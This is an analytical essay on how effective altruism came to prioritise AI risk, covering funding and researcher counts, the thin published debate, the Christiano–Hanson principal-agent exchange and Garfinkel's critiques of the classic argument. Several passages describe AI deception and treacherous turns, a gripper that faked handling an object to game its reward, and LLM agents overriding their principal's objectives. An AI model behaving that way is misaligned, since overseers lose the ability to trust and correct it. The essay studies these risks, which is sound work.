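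Todd also combined money and labour by valuing a year of work at $100,000, which put AI's share of the movement's resources at 13%. He warned that this value could be wrong by a factor of ten. Even then, AI's share would be well below half, at about 10% if a year of work were worth $10,000 and about 17% if it were worth $1 million.

### How many people worked on it

The number of people is harder to establish. Todd's calculation implies that about 430 highly engaged effective altruists were working on AI in 2019. He later noted that he had confused two levels of engagement when counting people, so his percentage is more reliable than the headcount. A year earlier, Garfinkel had put the figure at under a hundred people worldwide. The two were counting different things. A student who spends some evenings on AI governance might say in a survey that they work on AI, but Garfinkel would not have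 counted them among the field's researchers.

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) collected earlier estimates of the number of full-time technical researchers: about 30 in 2017 (Todd), about 50 in 2020 (a Vox article), and fewer than 100 in 2021 (a presentation). McAleese then went through the organizations one by one and estimated that there were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers in 2022, with a combined range of 140 to 761.

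Part of this apparent tenfold rise in technical researchers over five years comes from a change in who was counting. McAleese included more organizations than others had, which he suggested was one reason his number was higher. He also fitted a growth curve of 28% a year by assuming that every organization had grown linearly from zero on its founding day to its 2022 size. The curve therefore mostly reflects the founding dates of organizations that still existed in 2022, and isn't much use as a check on the earlier estimates.

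Readers disagreed with much of McAleese's list. One argued that the non-technical total should fall from 93 to about 55, mainly because several policy centres had few people who worked on AI safety by his definition. Another noticed that he had counted some authors twice, once at their employer and again as contributors to a discussion site. McAleese revised many of the entries, but he and the reader never agreed about CSET, where he counted ten people and the reader insisted on well under ten. CSET received the largest grant of 2019 but hardly shows up in the headcount. Someone tracking AI risk by funding could therefore look at CSET and reach nearly the opposite view of how much had changed from someone counting researchers.

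The evidence supports a rise from a few dozen full-time technical AI safety researchers to between one hundred and a few hundred by 2021 or 2022. That is not many people in absolute terms, but it is a lot for a movement with perhaps 2,000 highly engaged members. McAleese cites an estimate that 450 of those members were working on AI safety in 2021.

### Why careers advice could lean so heavily on AI

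Garfinkel observed in 2018 that 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's local groups and conferences, often singled out AI safety and governance as especially promising careers. AI's 10% share of the money seems small by comparison.

The share of money going to each cause reflects what everyone gave in a year, and much of the global health money came through GiveWell from people who, Todd says, wouldn't fund the other causes. Careers advice, by contrast, is about where one more person would help most. An adviser could welcome global health receiving 44% of donations and still advise nobody to work on it, because charities that hand out malaria nets can use more money without hiring more effective altruists. Todd described global health as already in "deployment" mode, while other causes were still building capacity and working out what to support.

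AI safety had the opposite problem. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd recalled arguing in 2015 that money for longtermist causes had grown faster than the number of people interested, which would leave a shortage of people with the skills to use it. If that is right, recruiting a good researcher, who would add 1% to a field of a hundred people, could matter more than another donation.

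The leaders also wanted AI to have a larger share of the movement's resources, 28% rather than the 13% Todd thought it had. No other cause on his list had so large a shortfall in percentage points. They wanted biosecurity to have 9%, and it already had about 8%. Someone who used those numbers as careers advice would steer a person undecided between AI and biological risks toward AI, which is the case Garfinkel was uneasy about. Todd did say that anyone who could work on either global health or a cause with too few resources, and was unsure which suited them, should "default away from global health". But he thought personal fit and other ways of judging which problems are most pressing should count for much more than these percentages.

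Todd noted that the 2020 meeting had a higher share of staff from longtermist organizations than a similar meeting the year before, which may have affected the answers, though the two meetings' results were very close. He also looked at EA Forum readers who had answered the 2019 EA Survey, and they too seemed to want considerably more for AI than it was getting.

That last comparison needs care because the leaders said what percentage of resources each cause should get, while the survey asked for people's top cause. Somebody could name global poverty as their top cause and still want a quarter of all resources to go to AI. So Garfinkel's remark that most effective altruists did not rank AI first is compatible with widespread support for giving it more resources. The survey also asked which causes people were *working* on, but it dropped that question in 2020, so it has no later figure to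 compare with Todd's 18%.

This evidence supports a narrower version of the premise than people sometimes state. Money for AI risk was growing quickly from almost nothing, AI was the most common single cause among the movement's most engaged members, and the people who ran its organizations wanted it to be about twice as large. None of this settles how much argument a shift of that size called for.

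### The scale since 2021

In 2021, few people seem to have expected AI funding to grow rapidly. Dillon collected predictions from a handful of forecasters, who expected Open Philanthropy's AI grants to be around $64 million in 2025, about the same as in 2019, and to fall to $39 million by 2030. Dillon found that surprisingly low. The forecasters were also very unsure, with the middle half of their range for 2030 running from about $10 million to $145 million.

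AI safety made up a small part of Coefficient Giving's grants from 2017 to 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), relying on a LessWrong analysis, puts the amount at $336 million, about 12% of the total. *AI safety funder bulletin* still ranks the organization as by far the biggest funder in the field, with AI one of a dozen causes it supports.

The balance between causes may now be shifting. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), another writer's November update of Maule's tally, reported that total grantmaking had been falling since 2022 and that AI and other longtermist causes were squeezing global health. The 2025 figures were rough estimates, and data added later changed some of the conclusions. The decline is also hard to reconcile with Longterm Wiki's figure of over $1 billion directed by Coefficient Giving across all its causes in 2025.

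The growth in people is clearer. McAleese repeated his count in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) and found the equivalent of about 600 full-time people in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from 400 in total three years earlier. The new count had the same problems as the old one. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which McAleese listed as having 25 people, said that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks he had in mind. One organization appears twice in his technical list, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other. But an academic who works on technical safety thought the total was probably too low, because many people in universities do this research without belonging to a self-described AI safety organization.

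## What had been written by 2019, and who had answered it

Nobody keeps a list of the arguments and the answers to them, as funders do of their grants, so someone has to read the texts to check whether the newer arguments were short and detailed criticism was rare. A writer can set out an argument, criticise someone else's or reply to a critic, and a field can have plenty of one kind of writing and almost none of another. Form also matters, because a book has room to state every step, a journal article has to pass peer review, and a blog post can be published the day it is written.

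### The main texts

Hanson and Yudkowsky did all three kinds of writing in a long series of blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky argued for the sudden jump that the classic argument relies on, and Hanson answered that nearly all innovation has come in small steps, spread across many industries and places.

*Superintelligence* followed in 2014. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that he was a bit surprised by how few detailed, good-faith critiques it received. Many people attacked the book, but often with objections Bostrom had already answered, such as that a really intelligent machine would know better than to turn the world into paperclips. Garfinkel named three writers who had done much better: Hanson, Katja Grace and Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering.

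Not all of their criticism was about the book, though. The 2008 debate came six years before it, and Garfinkel later described Grace's critiques as more than a decade old. Tomasik did answer Bostrom directly, in one fairly long blog post, and Philosophical Disquisitions and Betz had also analyzed the book's argument premise by premise. That is still a small response to a book that many people, including Garfinkel, gave as their reason for taking up the subject.

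More writing appeared from 2018. That February Christiano published *Takeoff speeds*, a post arguing against expecting a sudden jump in AI abilities, and in 2019 he described his own scenario in *What failure looks like*. *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute, questioned how well the classic picture fitted the way engineers build AI systems. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors wrote *Risks from learned optimization*, about systems that pick up unintended goals during training. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell made a case for concern in his book *Human Compatible*.

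| Date | Work | Form | Kind of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate | Long series of blog posts | Argument, criticism and reply |
| 2010 or earlier, by Garfinkel's account | Grace's critiques | A couple of blog posts | Criticism of the classic argument |
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Book | Classic argument |
| 2014 or later | Tomasik's reply to Bostrom | One fairly long blog post | Criticism of the classic argument |
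| February 2018 | *Takeoff speeds* | Blog post | Criticism of the classic argument |
| 2019 | *What failure looks like* | Blog post, about ten minutes' reading | Newer argument |
| 2019 | Hanson's answer to it | Blog post, about five minutes' reading | Criticism of a newer argument |
| 2019 | *Reframing Superintelligence* | Long report | Criticism of the classic argument |
| June 2019 | *Risks from learned optimization* | Paper posted online | Newer argument |
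| 2019 | *Human Compatible* | Book | Argument, less tied to any one scenario |

The table isn't complete. A footnote at the start of Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives examples of earlier statements of the worry, and two of those up to 2019 are missing here, by Stephen Hawking and the physicist Max Tegmark. But the footnote has only six examples from those years, none of them a journal article, so the table probably hasn't missed a large literature.

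Christiano's scenario existed only in short posts, but not all of the newer arguments did. Russell's book is the clearest exception. In 2020 Garfinkel called it probably the best introduction to the risks from AI, partly because it focuses less than other accounts on any particular way that AI might develop. The book came out around the time he was recording his interview, so he can hardly have had it in mind when he spoke of a couple of blog posts.

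The paper on learned optimization is a more doubtful exception. It argues that training a system toward one goal may produce a system that pursues another, because pursuing either goal earned the same rewards in training. The usual comparison is with evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who use birth control. Garfinkel found the argument "still a little bit tenuous". In the thread of his Q&A, someone preparing a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter* called it the best current case for AI risk. When a reader asked where anybody had made that case apart from the original paper, the summarizer replied, "Oh man, I wish", and said some people were working on a crisper version. So by the middle of 2020 there was a full paper on how training might go wrong, but even someone who found the idea persuasive couldn't point to a written argument that this would lead to catastrophe.

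Part of the classic argument was also thinly defended. Garfinkel couldn't remember anything in *Superintelligence* that directly argued for a sudden jump over gradual progress, and he knew of nothing longer than a page that used human evolution to argue for one. A researcher in the Q&A thread considered writing the missing case, but guessed that even tripling everybody's confidence in a sudden jump would change what people did by no more than about 10%. The researcher decided that other work was more valuable and later confirmed that the piece had never been written. If many busy people each made a sensible choice like this one, an important argument could go unwritten for years.

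Technical researchers had written even less about existential risk. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, noted that no technical research agenda they knew of explicitly discussed the subject at length, although they listed five agendas on AI safety published between 2014 and 2018. They offered four possible reasons:

- Existential safety concerns so many people, present and future, that a single researcher can hardly pursue it alone.
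- Computer scientists have no custom of writing about the harm their work might do.
- Most of the relevant work also bears on smaller safety and ethics problems, and researchers explain it in those terms because they are more concrete.
- The idea first became popular through science fiction, and sensational press coverage puts some academics off.

If the third reason is right, someone could read much of the safety research without learning that the researchers were worried about extinction, and the field's reasoning would seem less developed to outsiders than it was. But Critch and Krueger made a narrower point than Garfinkel. They acknowledged a "large volume of contemporary thinking" on the risk, much of it informal, and did not try to show that a catastrophe was likely. Their report runs to more than a hundred pages and examines 29 research directions. It would help someone already worried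 about the risk choose a project, but it would be much less useful to a donor deciding whether the concern was justified.

### Christiano, Hanson and the economics of delegation

The exchange that Garfinkel said had fizzled out best shows what happened when someone did criticise a newer argument. Christiano's post has two parts. In the first, AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure. A system can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help him work out whether electing her would bring about the society he wants. So companies increase profits by manipulating their customers, police forces reduce complaints by creating a false sense of security, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society. In the second part, some systems come to seek influence and game whatever standards people apply to them, until so many fail together that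 nobody can recover control.

Hanson answered in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this was the principal-agent problem, a familiar difficulty of delegating work. Because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, the agent may earn more than the job would otherwise pay, and economists call the extra earnings agency rents. Hanson thought it plausible that the principal's losses grow roughly in proportion to the work. If AI systems produce value *V* and their principals lose a fixed share *s* of it, the principals keep (1 − *s*)*V*, which rises with *V*. People would end up worse off only if the losses grew faster than the gains, and he knew of no support for that in the academic literature.

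Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy results and agents who can easily coordinate, but Hanson said greater intelligence is not one of them. Agents in the usual models are already perfectly rational, he said, and still earn only modest rents. He doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse by choosing cleverer advisers. He thought anyone who believed AI was radically different should have to argue for it. Even then, he saw little reason to work on the problem so long before anyone knew the details.

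Christiano replied in the comments that the models assume both the principal and the agent are infinitely clever. Once the principal has limits, he argued, a gap in ability works much like a gap in information, which does raise the cost of delegation. In his version of the example, the child is worse off when the king next door gets much cleverer advisers, because keeping up means handing over more and more decisions. He thought the outcome he described was close to one Hanson had set aside as a separate and familiar worry, in which AI systems grow rich and eventually control most capital.

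Hanson wasn't persuaded. He said the post was plainly about agents manipulating the people they serve, and that he knew of some models with limited principals and perfectly rational agents that didn't show huge rents. Shah pointed out that in the standard models a rational principal can always refuse to delegate, and so never does worse than with no agent at all. Such models can't show AI making people worse off, even if it would. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, objected that the models assume somebody can enforce the contract.

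"Fizzled out" is therefore a little unfair to the discussion, which had arrived at a question anyone with access to the journals could look into, namely what economists' models show when the agent is much cleverer than the principal. One reader tried, found no such models and asked Hanson for references. Hanson's general view didn't change. In September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he maintained that it was too early to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later.

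Carlier and Davidson published their review, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, as a blog post of about 3,000 words in February 2020. They searched the literature, consulted several contract theorists and found just two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Economists more often study the opposite case, such as a firm that takes advantage of a customer's mistakes. Hanson's objection depended on evidence about clever agents and weak principals, and hardly any existed.

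They also asked Christiano what he had meant, and he said that agency rents could be quite ordinary in his scenario. AI systems would use them to become collectively rich and influential, and people would lose out later, through conflict or by losing much of their say over the future. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Economists can model how much an agent will earn, but principal-agent models don't cover what the agent does with the money afterwards.

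Carlier and Davidson reached a similar result for the classic argument, in which the danger is that a designer never thinks of some catastrophic thing the system could do. Nearly all the models leave this danger out, because in them the principal knows all the agent's options. The economist Daniel Garrett told them it would be easy to include. Suppose someone rewards a system for reducing carbon dioxide and has only carbon capture in mind. If a chemical reaction that kills everyone would also reduce carbon dioxide, the reward gives the system an incentive to cause that reaction. Garrett suggested that economists may have paid little attention to such cases because the conclusion is so immediate.

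So the review removed an objection to Christiano's scenario but gave little reason to believe the scenario. It left open how large the rents would be. They would be larger if the work were complicated and hard for people to monitor, and smaller if AI systems that are cheap to copy competed with each other. The review also left open whether AI systems would use their wealth against people, which would do most to turn a loss of money into a catastrophe.

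A moderator on LessWrong pointed out that Carlier and Davidson did not explain how they had searched, which makes even their finding about missing papers less secure. Hanson complained that they had overstated his position. He said he had never called the literature strong evidence against Christiano, only that people who consider AI a special case should have to argue for it. He added that if a principal's ignorance mattered so much, they ought to build models of it.

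Publishing the review improved it, too. Carlier and Davidson originally wrote that AI agents *will* get some rents. Dai asked for a source, since enough competition might eliminate rents, and they changed the word to *could*. A few friends reading a private document can easily miss small errors like this.

Before Christiano wrote his post, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) had proposed that work on AI learn from economic research on contracts that don't specify what should happen in every situation. Garfinkel asked in the interview for someone to study the principal-agent literature in depth, but the long list of works that Lempel and colleagues published with the interview doesn't include the 2018 paper.

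Researchers still use the principal-agent framing. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies it to "scheming", in which AI agents secretly pursue goals of their own. A comment under Hanson's post describes a 2023 experiment in which Phelps and Ranson found that agents based on the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. Hanson's original question was whether delegation gets worse as agents get smarter, and two models are too few to answer it.

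### A shortage of criticism or of readers for it

When Dai objected that people on LessWrong had already noticed many of the flaws in the classic argument, he linked four of his own posts and comments, chosen because they were the easiest for him to find. He granted that Garfinkel had made the case against the argument more systematically and prominently. Dai was himself pessimistic about AI, but for reasons he thought the classic argument mostly failed to capture.

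Garfinkel replied that he hadn't meant to suggest that nobody had noticed, and named Hanson and Grace as people who had. He and Dai disagreed less than it first appears, because some people in a community can spot a flaw while most members go on relying on the argument, especially if the criticism is scattered through comment threads and a newcomer has to know whom to look for. Dai had seen ideas get lost this way. When Ngo published his list of six arguments for AI safety, Dai commented that he had been pushing another one since the early days, apparently without much success, since it wasn't on the list.

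For the classic argument, the evidence suggests that the main problem was too little attention to existing critiques. Hanson wrote in 2019 that the number of people worried about AI had grown vastly since his debate with Yudkowsky, but with "almost no interest in my critique". Garfinkel thought that Grace's and Tomasik's posts had also received little attention, and said he didn't really know why. Howie Lempel, who interviewed Garfinkel for 80,000 Hours, said he couldn't understand how he had missed some of the argument's problems until he read Garfinkel's work, given how many people had made big life changes because of Bostrom's book.

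Christiano's post of February 2018 argued against a sudden jump, as Hanson had done ten years earlier, but this time people listened. Garfinkel thought the post had been "pretty influential" in changing the community's views, and he saw no clear reason why somebody couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s. Perhaps Christiano put the case better, or another decade of gradual progress in machine learning had made it easier to believe. It may also have helped that he worked on AI safety and shared the community's worry, while Hanson was an outside critic who thought the effort premature. Only the last explanation would reflect badly on the readers, and the record doesn't show how much each one mattered.

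Defenders of the classic argument also wrote few replies. Garfinkel said he had not seen a very detailed rebuttal of Hanson's and Christiano's arguments against sudden jumps, and he had received little pushback on his own writing on the subject. Some people did tell him he gave arguments too little weight merely because nobody had written them up properly.

Criticism of the newer arguments was itself scarce. Hanson's five-minute post was the main published challenge to Christiano's scenario, and nobody checked it carefully against the economics for most of a year. After Carlier and Davidson did so, LessWrong's moderators featured their review and Garfinkel largely accepted its conclusion, so careful work could find readers quickly. But the review rejected an objection to a well-liked argument, and the community would have faced a harder test if the objection had been right.

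## Gaps that close reading found in the classic argument

A shortage of critics matters more if the argument had flaws. Garfinkel worked through the classic argument and, in his interview with Lempel and colleagues, raised three main objections. He doubted that AI would leap ahead suddenly, and that people would build a powerful system and only then have to choose its goals. He also thought it was a mistake to predict what engineers will build by counting everything they could build.

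### The sudden jump

Garfinkel borrowed Yudkowsky's phrase "brain in the box" for a story he thought many accounts of AI risk relied on. In this story, AI has only narrow uses for years and changes the world rather little. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, somebody has a single system about as capable as a person at almost everything, and soon afterwards it is far more capable than anyone. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) separates this into two hypotheses that people often discuss together, "sudden emergence" and "explosive aftermath". The usual argument from self-improvement supports only the second, because it starts from a system that can already do AI research about as well as people.

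He thought it more likely that AI systems would take on a few more human tasks each year, while individual systems gradually became more general. The first system that could do everything a person can would then already be better than people at most of it, and many other powerful systems would already exist. Drexler's report suggests another possibility, that specialized systems keep outperforming general ones and very general systems never matter much.

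If progress is gradual, a flaw in how people train AI should first show up in systems too weak to do lasting damage. Developers could learn from these failures and use some AI systems to monitor others. Garfinkel thought this made a treacherous turn much less likely to take everyone by surprise, since clumsy attempts at deception should come before skilful ones. He mentioned a robotic gripper, trained in simulation, that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be handling it.

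Lempel asked whether a system might wait to lie until it was confident of getting away with it. Garfinkel answered that even if lies succeeded 90% of the time, people would catch some of them once there were enough systems. If 50 systems each tried once, and their chances were independent, the probability that all 50 lies went unnoticed would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But the chances might not be independent, because systems built the same way could all hold back for the same reason. Then the early failures that were supposed to warn people wouldn't happen.

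Garfinkel put the chance of a really large jump below 10%, though he called the number somewhat made up. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reaches a similar view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly whatever people can. It finds that single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare in technology, and calls the arguments that AGI would be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so". A commenter on *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* looked at 50 technologies and found that big jumps were much more common than the 5% others had assumed, which would make a jump in AI less surprising. But one of the examples is the Bessemer process for making steel, which gave nobody the power to override all opposition, so even a high rate of big jumps wouldn't establish the kind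 of jump the classic argument needs.

Garfinkel thought evidence from human evolution might change his mind. Our ancestors went from crude tools to moon landings in relatively few generations, probably without many genetic changes. If AI development followed the same path over a century, almost everything interesting might happen in the last year or month. He wanted someone to work out whether the comparison holds.

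A reader of Garfinkel's Forum Q&A, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, asked whether a lead of a few months might be enough for one system to pull ahead, and whether several misaligned systems would be dangerous even if none did. Garfinkel was unsure how uneven progress would have to be for one group to get far ahead. He agreed that rivalry among such systems would not protect people, just as wars between human communities do not protect endangered gorillas. He expected gradual progress to help mainly by giving people warning and time to learn.

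In a comment on Adamczewski's piece, Shah had already questioned how much good a warning would do. He argued that an early system's misalignment might be obvious but hard to fix, and that people might keep using the system because it was "aligned enough" to be useful at its modest level of ability. He did expect people to cope, but mostly out of a general faith in humanity, since he knew of no specific account of how they would. Another commenter imagined decades of worsening accidents in which some countries ban the research and others speed it up, hoping that smarter systems will help solve the problem. I find this the most damaging reply to Garfinkel, because a warning only helps if people know what to do about it and can agree to do it.

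### Ability and goals

Garfinkel accepted the orthogonality thesis, that a superintelligent system could in principle have almost any goal. He objected to a picture that often came with it, in which AI grows steadily more capable and researchers must separately work out how to give it good goals before a deadline. Yudkowsky, for example, often asked how to get a superintelligent system to move a strawberry to a plate without destroying the world. Garfinkel thought this didn't match how people build AI, since nobody makes a superintelligence first and then gives it a task.

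His simplest example was a thermostat. An engineer fits a metal strip that expands with heat and cuts off the current at a certain temperature. That one step makes the device act as if it is trying to keep the room at a steady temperature, and also makes it able to do so. Something similar happens in reinforcement learning, where a system tries different actions and receives a score, called a reward. The system starts out behaving more or less at random, and feedback gives it both a goal and the skill to achieve it.

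Suppose a developer wants a house-cleaning robot and writes a reward that depends only on how little dust is left. In simulation, the robot may throw out dusty valuables and rip open cushions to get at the dust inside. Garfinkel said the developer would notice the mistake, probably before the robot had learned to operate a door knob, let alone take over the world. A robot that anyone would want needs ways to learn what people care about, perhaps from their feedback or by watching someone clean. These are alignment techniques, so a lack of progress on alignment would also delay useful products, which makes the deadline less pressing.

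Mistakes can be harder to see in a city plan than in a cleaning robot's work. Garfinkel acknowledged that alignment techniques might become good enough to produce sensible-looking plans while leaving faults that nobody could spot. For this to end in human extinction, he argued, a promising training method would have to produce systems willing to kill everyone, and people would have to miss the method's problems until they had built such a system. He doubted both, the second largely because he expected gradual progress. Someone who expects a sudden jump can therefore reject a good part of this objection too.

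Another commenter in the Q&A thought that a close link between abilities and goals could make things worse. People might know exactly which goals they wanted an AI to have but find that their methods could only produce capable systems with other goals. Garfinkel agreed that this was possible, but he thought no sane developer would knowingly release such a system, an answer that assumes developers would know what they had built. The remaining risks he saw were states that kept one as a doomsday weapon and groups that wanted to destroy the world, and he considered both unlikely to cause extinction.

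The same commenter cited GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as an example of ability that seemed to come separately from goals. Garfinkel replied that GPT-3 did have a goal in a loose sense, to produce text that would be unsurprising on the internet, and that training had given it the goal and the skill together. That description is fair, but its sense of "goal" is so broad that it is hard to say what ability without a goal would look like.

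### Aeroplanes with open windows

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that most goals would give a capable system reasons to gain power. Many writers seemed to conclude that developers would therefore probably build a system that seeks power. Garfinkel compared this to predicting what aeroplanes will look like from a list of all possible aeroplanes. If a plane has 100 windows that can each be open or closed, all but one of the 2^100 combinations include an open window. But we can't use this to predict which planes engineers will build, because they don't choose designs at random.

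The chance that developers will build a dangerous system is the sum of the chances that they build each dangerous design. It equals the share of possible designs that are dangerous only if every design is equally likely to be built. The risk therefore depends on whether the development process tends to favour harmless systems. Garfinkel thought it did, partly for the reasons he had already given. He also thought that small changes to a neural network's parameters usually change its behaviour only slightly, which lets developers improve it step by step. He warned that he was no expert on this, and that a system may behave differently in situations unlike those in its training.

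*Superintelligence* spends about ten pages on harmless-sounding commands, such as an order to make people happy, that go badly wrong when a machine follows them literally. Garfinkel couldn't see how developers would end up with such a literal-minded machine. If they trained it on examples of people responding to requests, or rewarded it when people were satisfied, it should learn what requests ordinarily mean.

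The reader who had asked about a lead of a few months also answered the aeroplane comparison, arguing that an AI that gathers power and is willing to kill for its goals is more powerful than one that holds back. When many groups are competing, the first to build such an AI may therefore gain a huge advantage. Grabbing resources might make an AI better at its job, whereas an open window makes a plane worse. Engineers can also see an open window, but developers can't see the faults involved in a treacherous turn. Garfinkel's comparison still shows that disaster isn't probable merely because most possible goals would lead to it, but it doesn't show that disaster is improbable.

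### Incomplete or false

Sammy Martin was the reader who told Garfinkel that the classic argument took a reasonable idea too literally. His earlier post, *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, distinguishes discontinuous progress from fast but continuous progress. In the Q&A, he made the same point about the other two objections. He argued that the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses were true and that any argument for AI risk needs them, but that it also needs reasons to think they apply to the systems people will build. He compared the history to the early development of a scientific field, in which researchers gradually fill in a vague picture, and thought the only mistake was treating that picture as the whole argument.

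Garfinkel didn't think either thesis was false as people usually state it. He thought they fell far short of establishing a high risk, although many writers had treated them as nearly enough. In his comparison with a published proof, his objections to the two theses point to missing steps, while the sudden jump is an assumption that might be wrong. He still thought people should put a lot of resources into finding out whether the risk was real.

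He and Martin disagree mainly about how bad the mistake was. People changed careers because of an argument with missing steps, which is enough to justify the complaint.

The maker of the 80-minute video reply, recorded for the AISafety.com reading group, said that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticized do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate. That is a good reason to be careful about blaming Bostrom for them. But an argument can depend on an assumption its author never states, and Garfinkel had described the sudden emergence of human-level AI as mostly a background assumption. He quoted Yudkowsky's essays and a MIRI talk for the inference from most possible goals.

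The video's maker also found a weak spot in the interview. Lempel had asked what would happen if narrow AI systems became very good at programming AI. Garfinkel replied that applied science involves many different tasks, as work at a chipmaker does, and that AI would probably take them over gradually. His answer doesn't quite address the possibility that programming AI is the task that matters most. Lempel later agreed that it would have been useful to press Garfinkel on this.

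### Zeno and vague concepts

Garfinkel used Zeno's paradox to explain how flaws like these could escape notice. In its best-known version, a person crossing a room must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on. Because there are infinitely many stages, it seems the person can never arrive. It is easier to say exactly what is wrong with this argument if you know that infinitely many distances can add up to a finite one, as in 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

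The gaps in the classic argument come from ordinary words with more than one meaning. "Sudden progress" can mean that human-level AI arrives suddenly or that AI advances suddenly after that. Calling intelligence and goals "independent" can mean that any combination of the two is possible or that developers produce them separately. "Most goals" can mean most possible goals or most of the goals that developers are likely to produce. The objection is easy to state once someone has separated the two meanings, but before that a critic may have only a vague sense that something is wrong.

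For that reason, Garfinkel was conflicted about the book's weaker critics. He didn't want to give much weight to an objection that Bostrom had already answered, but he thought the critics' unease was some evidence of a problem, especially since it seemed more common among people who knew machine learning. When an argument depends on vague concepts, he would rely more on common sense and on how similar cases have turned out. For instance, people have usually managed to fix the safety problems of new technologies. But this approach counts against a correct warning about an unprecedented danger as much as against a mistaken one.

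### What critics could have written in 2014

The aeroplane objection needed no new evidence. Any reader of Bostrom's 2012 paper could have pointed out that counting possible goals isn't enough to predict which ones developers will produce.

Hanson had already made much of the case against a sudden jump. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano's 2018 post as returning to some of Hanson's old arguments and adding new ones.

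Someone could have made the basic objection about abilities and goals in 2014, when *Superintelligence* came out. Thermostats and chess computers were already old, and Garfinkel noted that machine learning had largely overtaken older approaches to AI by then. Yet he recalled that the book's chapter on giving AI systems goals had only about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning. Experiments are needed to show how well AI systems can learn what people want, though, and GPT-3 did not yet exist.

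Shah didn't need new evidence for his reply either, but deciding between him and Garfinkel requires new evidence about what people do when a flawed system is too useful to give up.

Garfinkel concluded that new evidence could not fully explain why many longtermists had become more sceptical of the classic argument by 2020. He thought that in the first few years after Bostrom's book, people should have put more effort into criticizing the argument and restating it in terms of machine learning. He allowed that the newer, more sceptical views might be wrong, but thought the community would then have made a more recent mistake instead.

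## The reply that the reasoning existed but was unpublished

Garfinkel could judge the community's reasoning only by what he had read or heard. Other people may have noticed the same gaps years earlier, discussed them with colleagues, and either filled them or moved on to better arguments. The field was small, and many of its members knew each other and exchanged drafts. If they worked through the arguments in conversations, shared documents and closed meetings, the thin published record understates how carefully they thought. On this view, a funder who took part in those discussions had seen far better scrutiny than anyone could find online.

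### Evidence of private discussion

Adamczewski's piece on the shift in arguments was produced this way. He thanked thirteen people, including Drexler, Ngo, Shah and Garfinkel, so several of the people best placed to criticise it had seen it before the public did. He said it had significant flaws, but he was publishing it as it stood because he was starting a new job and didn't expect to have time to update it. He might otherwise have kept revising it in private for some time.

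In *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*, a 2019 question to LessWrong's readers, Dai said that the AI safety drafts people invited him to read often drew about ten times as many comments as a typical post on the Alignment Forum, a public site for safety research. Some comments only corrected typos, but many were substantial, and some came from people who almost never wrote in public. Many of the comments never became public, because the author disagreed with them or had no room for them in the final version.

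Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that safety researchers had very different pictures of the risk, and that many of these were "in people's heads or in private Google docs". He had learned most of what he knew about the case for a sudden jump through conversation. One argument he had heard was that AI systems will be able to do everything people can once developers use a certain amount of computing power, which can be roughly estimated from the human brain. If developers are already close to that amount, human-level AI must be near, and since present systems fall far short of people, the remaining progress has to be sudden. Garfinkel said he didn't really understand some of the steps and hadn't come across a thorough version that he could check.

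Two organizations also wrote down their reasons for publishing less. In *2018 update*, Nate Soares (2018) of MIRI explained that it would now keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirms that the policy applied to its research overall. MIRI had already tried closed retreats and rooms, where everyone understood that ideas could leave only through a tedious approval process, and its researchers reported that they could think more freely there.

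Open Philanthropy had taken a milder step in September 2016, when it stopped publishing in-depth accounts of most grants by default, according to its *Why we don’t write in detail about every grant*. In *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) described a rapidly growing gap between the reasons his organization had for its beliefs and the reasons it could share efficiently. For example, he had spent more than 70 hours on two posts about why AI was an outstanding cause for a philanthropist, but they gave only a broad outline of thinking that drew on many long conversations with experts. The staff who recommended grants now wrote up their reasons for colleagues, and other staff produced the public versions.

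There was a lot of private discussion, but most of this evidence reveals little about its content. MIRI was withholding technical research, such as work on new foundations for AI that would make systems easier to understand. That research could be excellent without strengthening the case that a catastrophe was likely. Soares thought that a 14-year-old could now skip years of confused debate by reading *Superintelligence*, which suggests he believed the basic case for concern was already in print. He also admitted that he was still confused about a central question, why training a system to pursue one goal might produce a system that pursues another. He could give various reasons to expect this, but he couldn't discuss large parts of the question without talking nonsense.

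### Which reasons for privacy apply to the case for a cause

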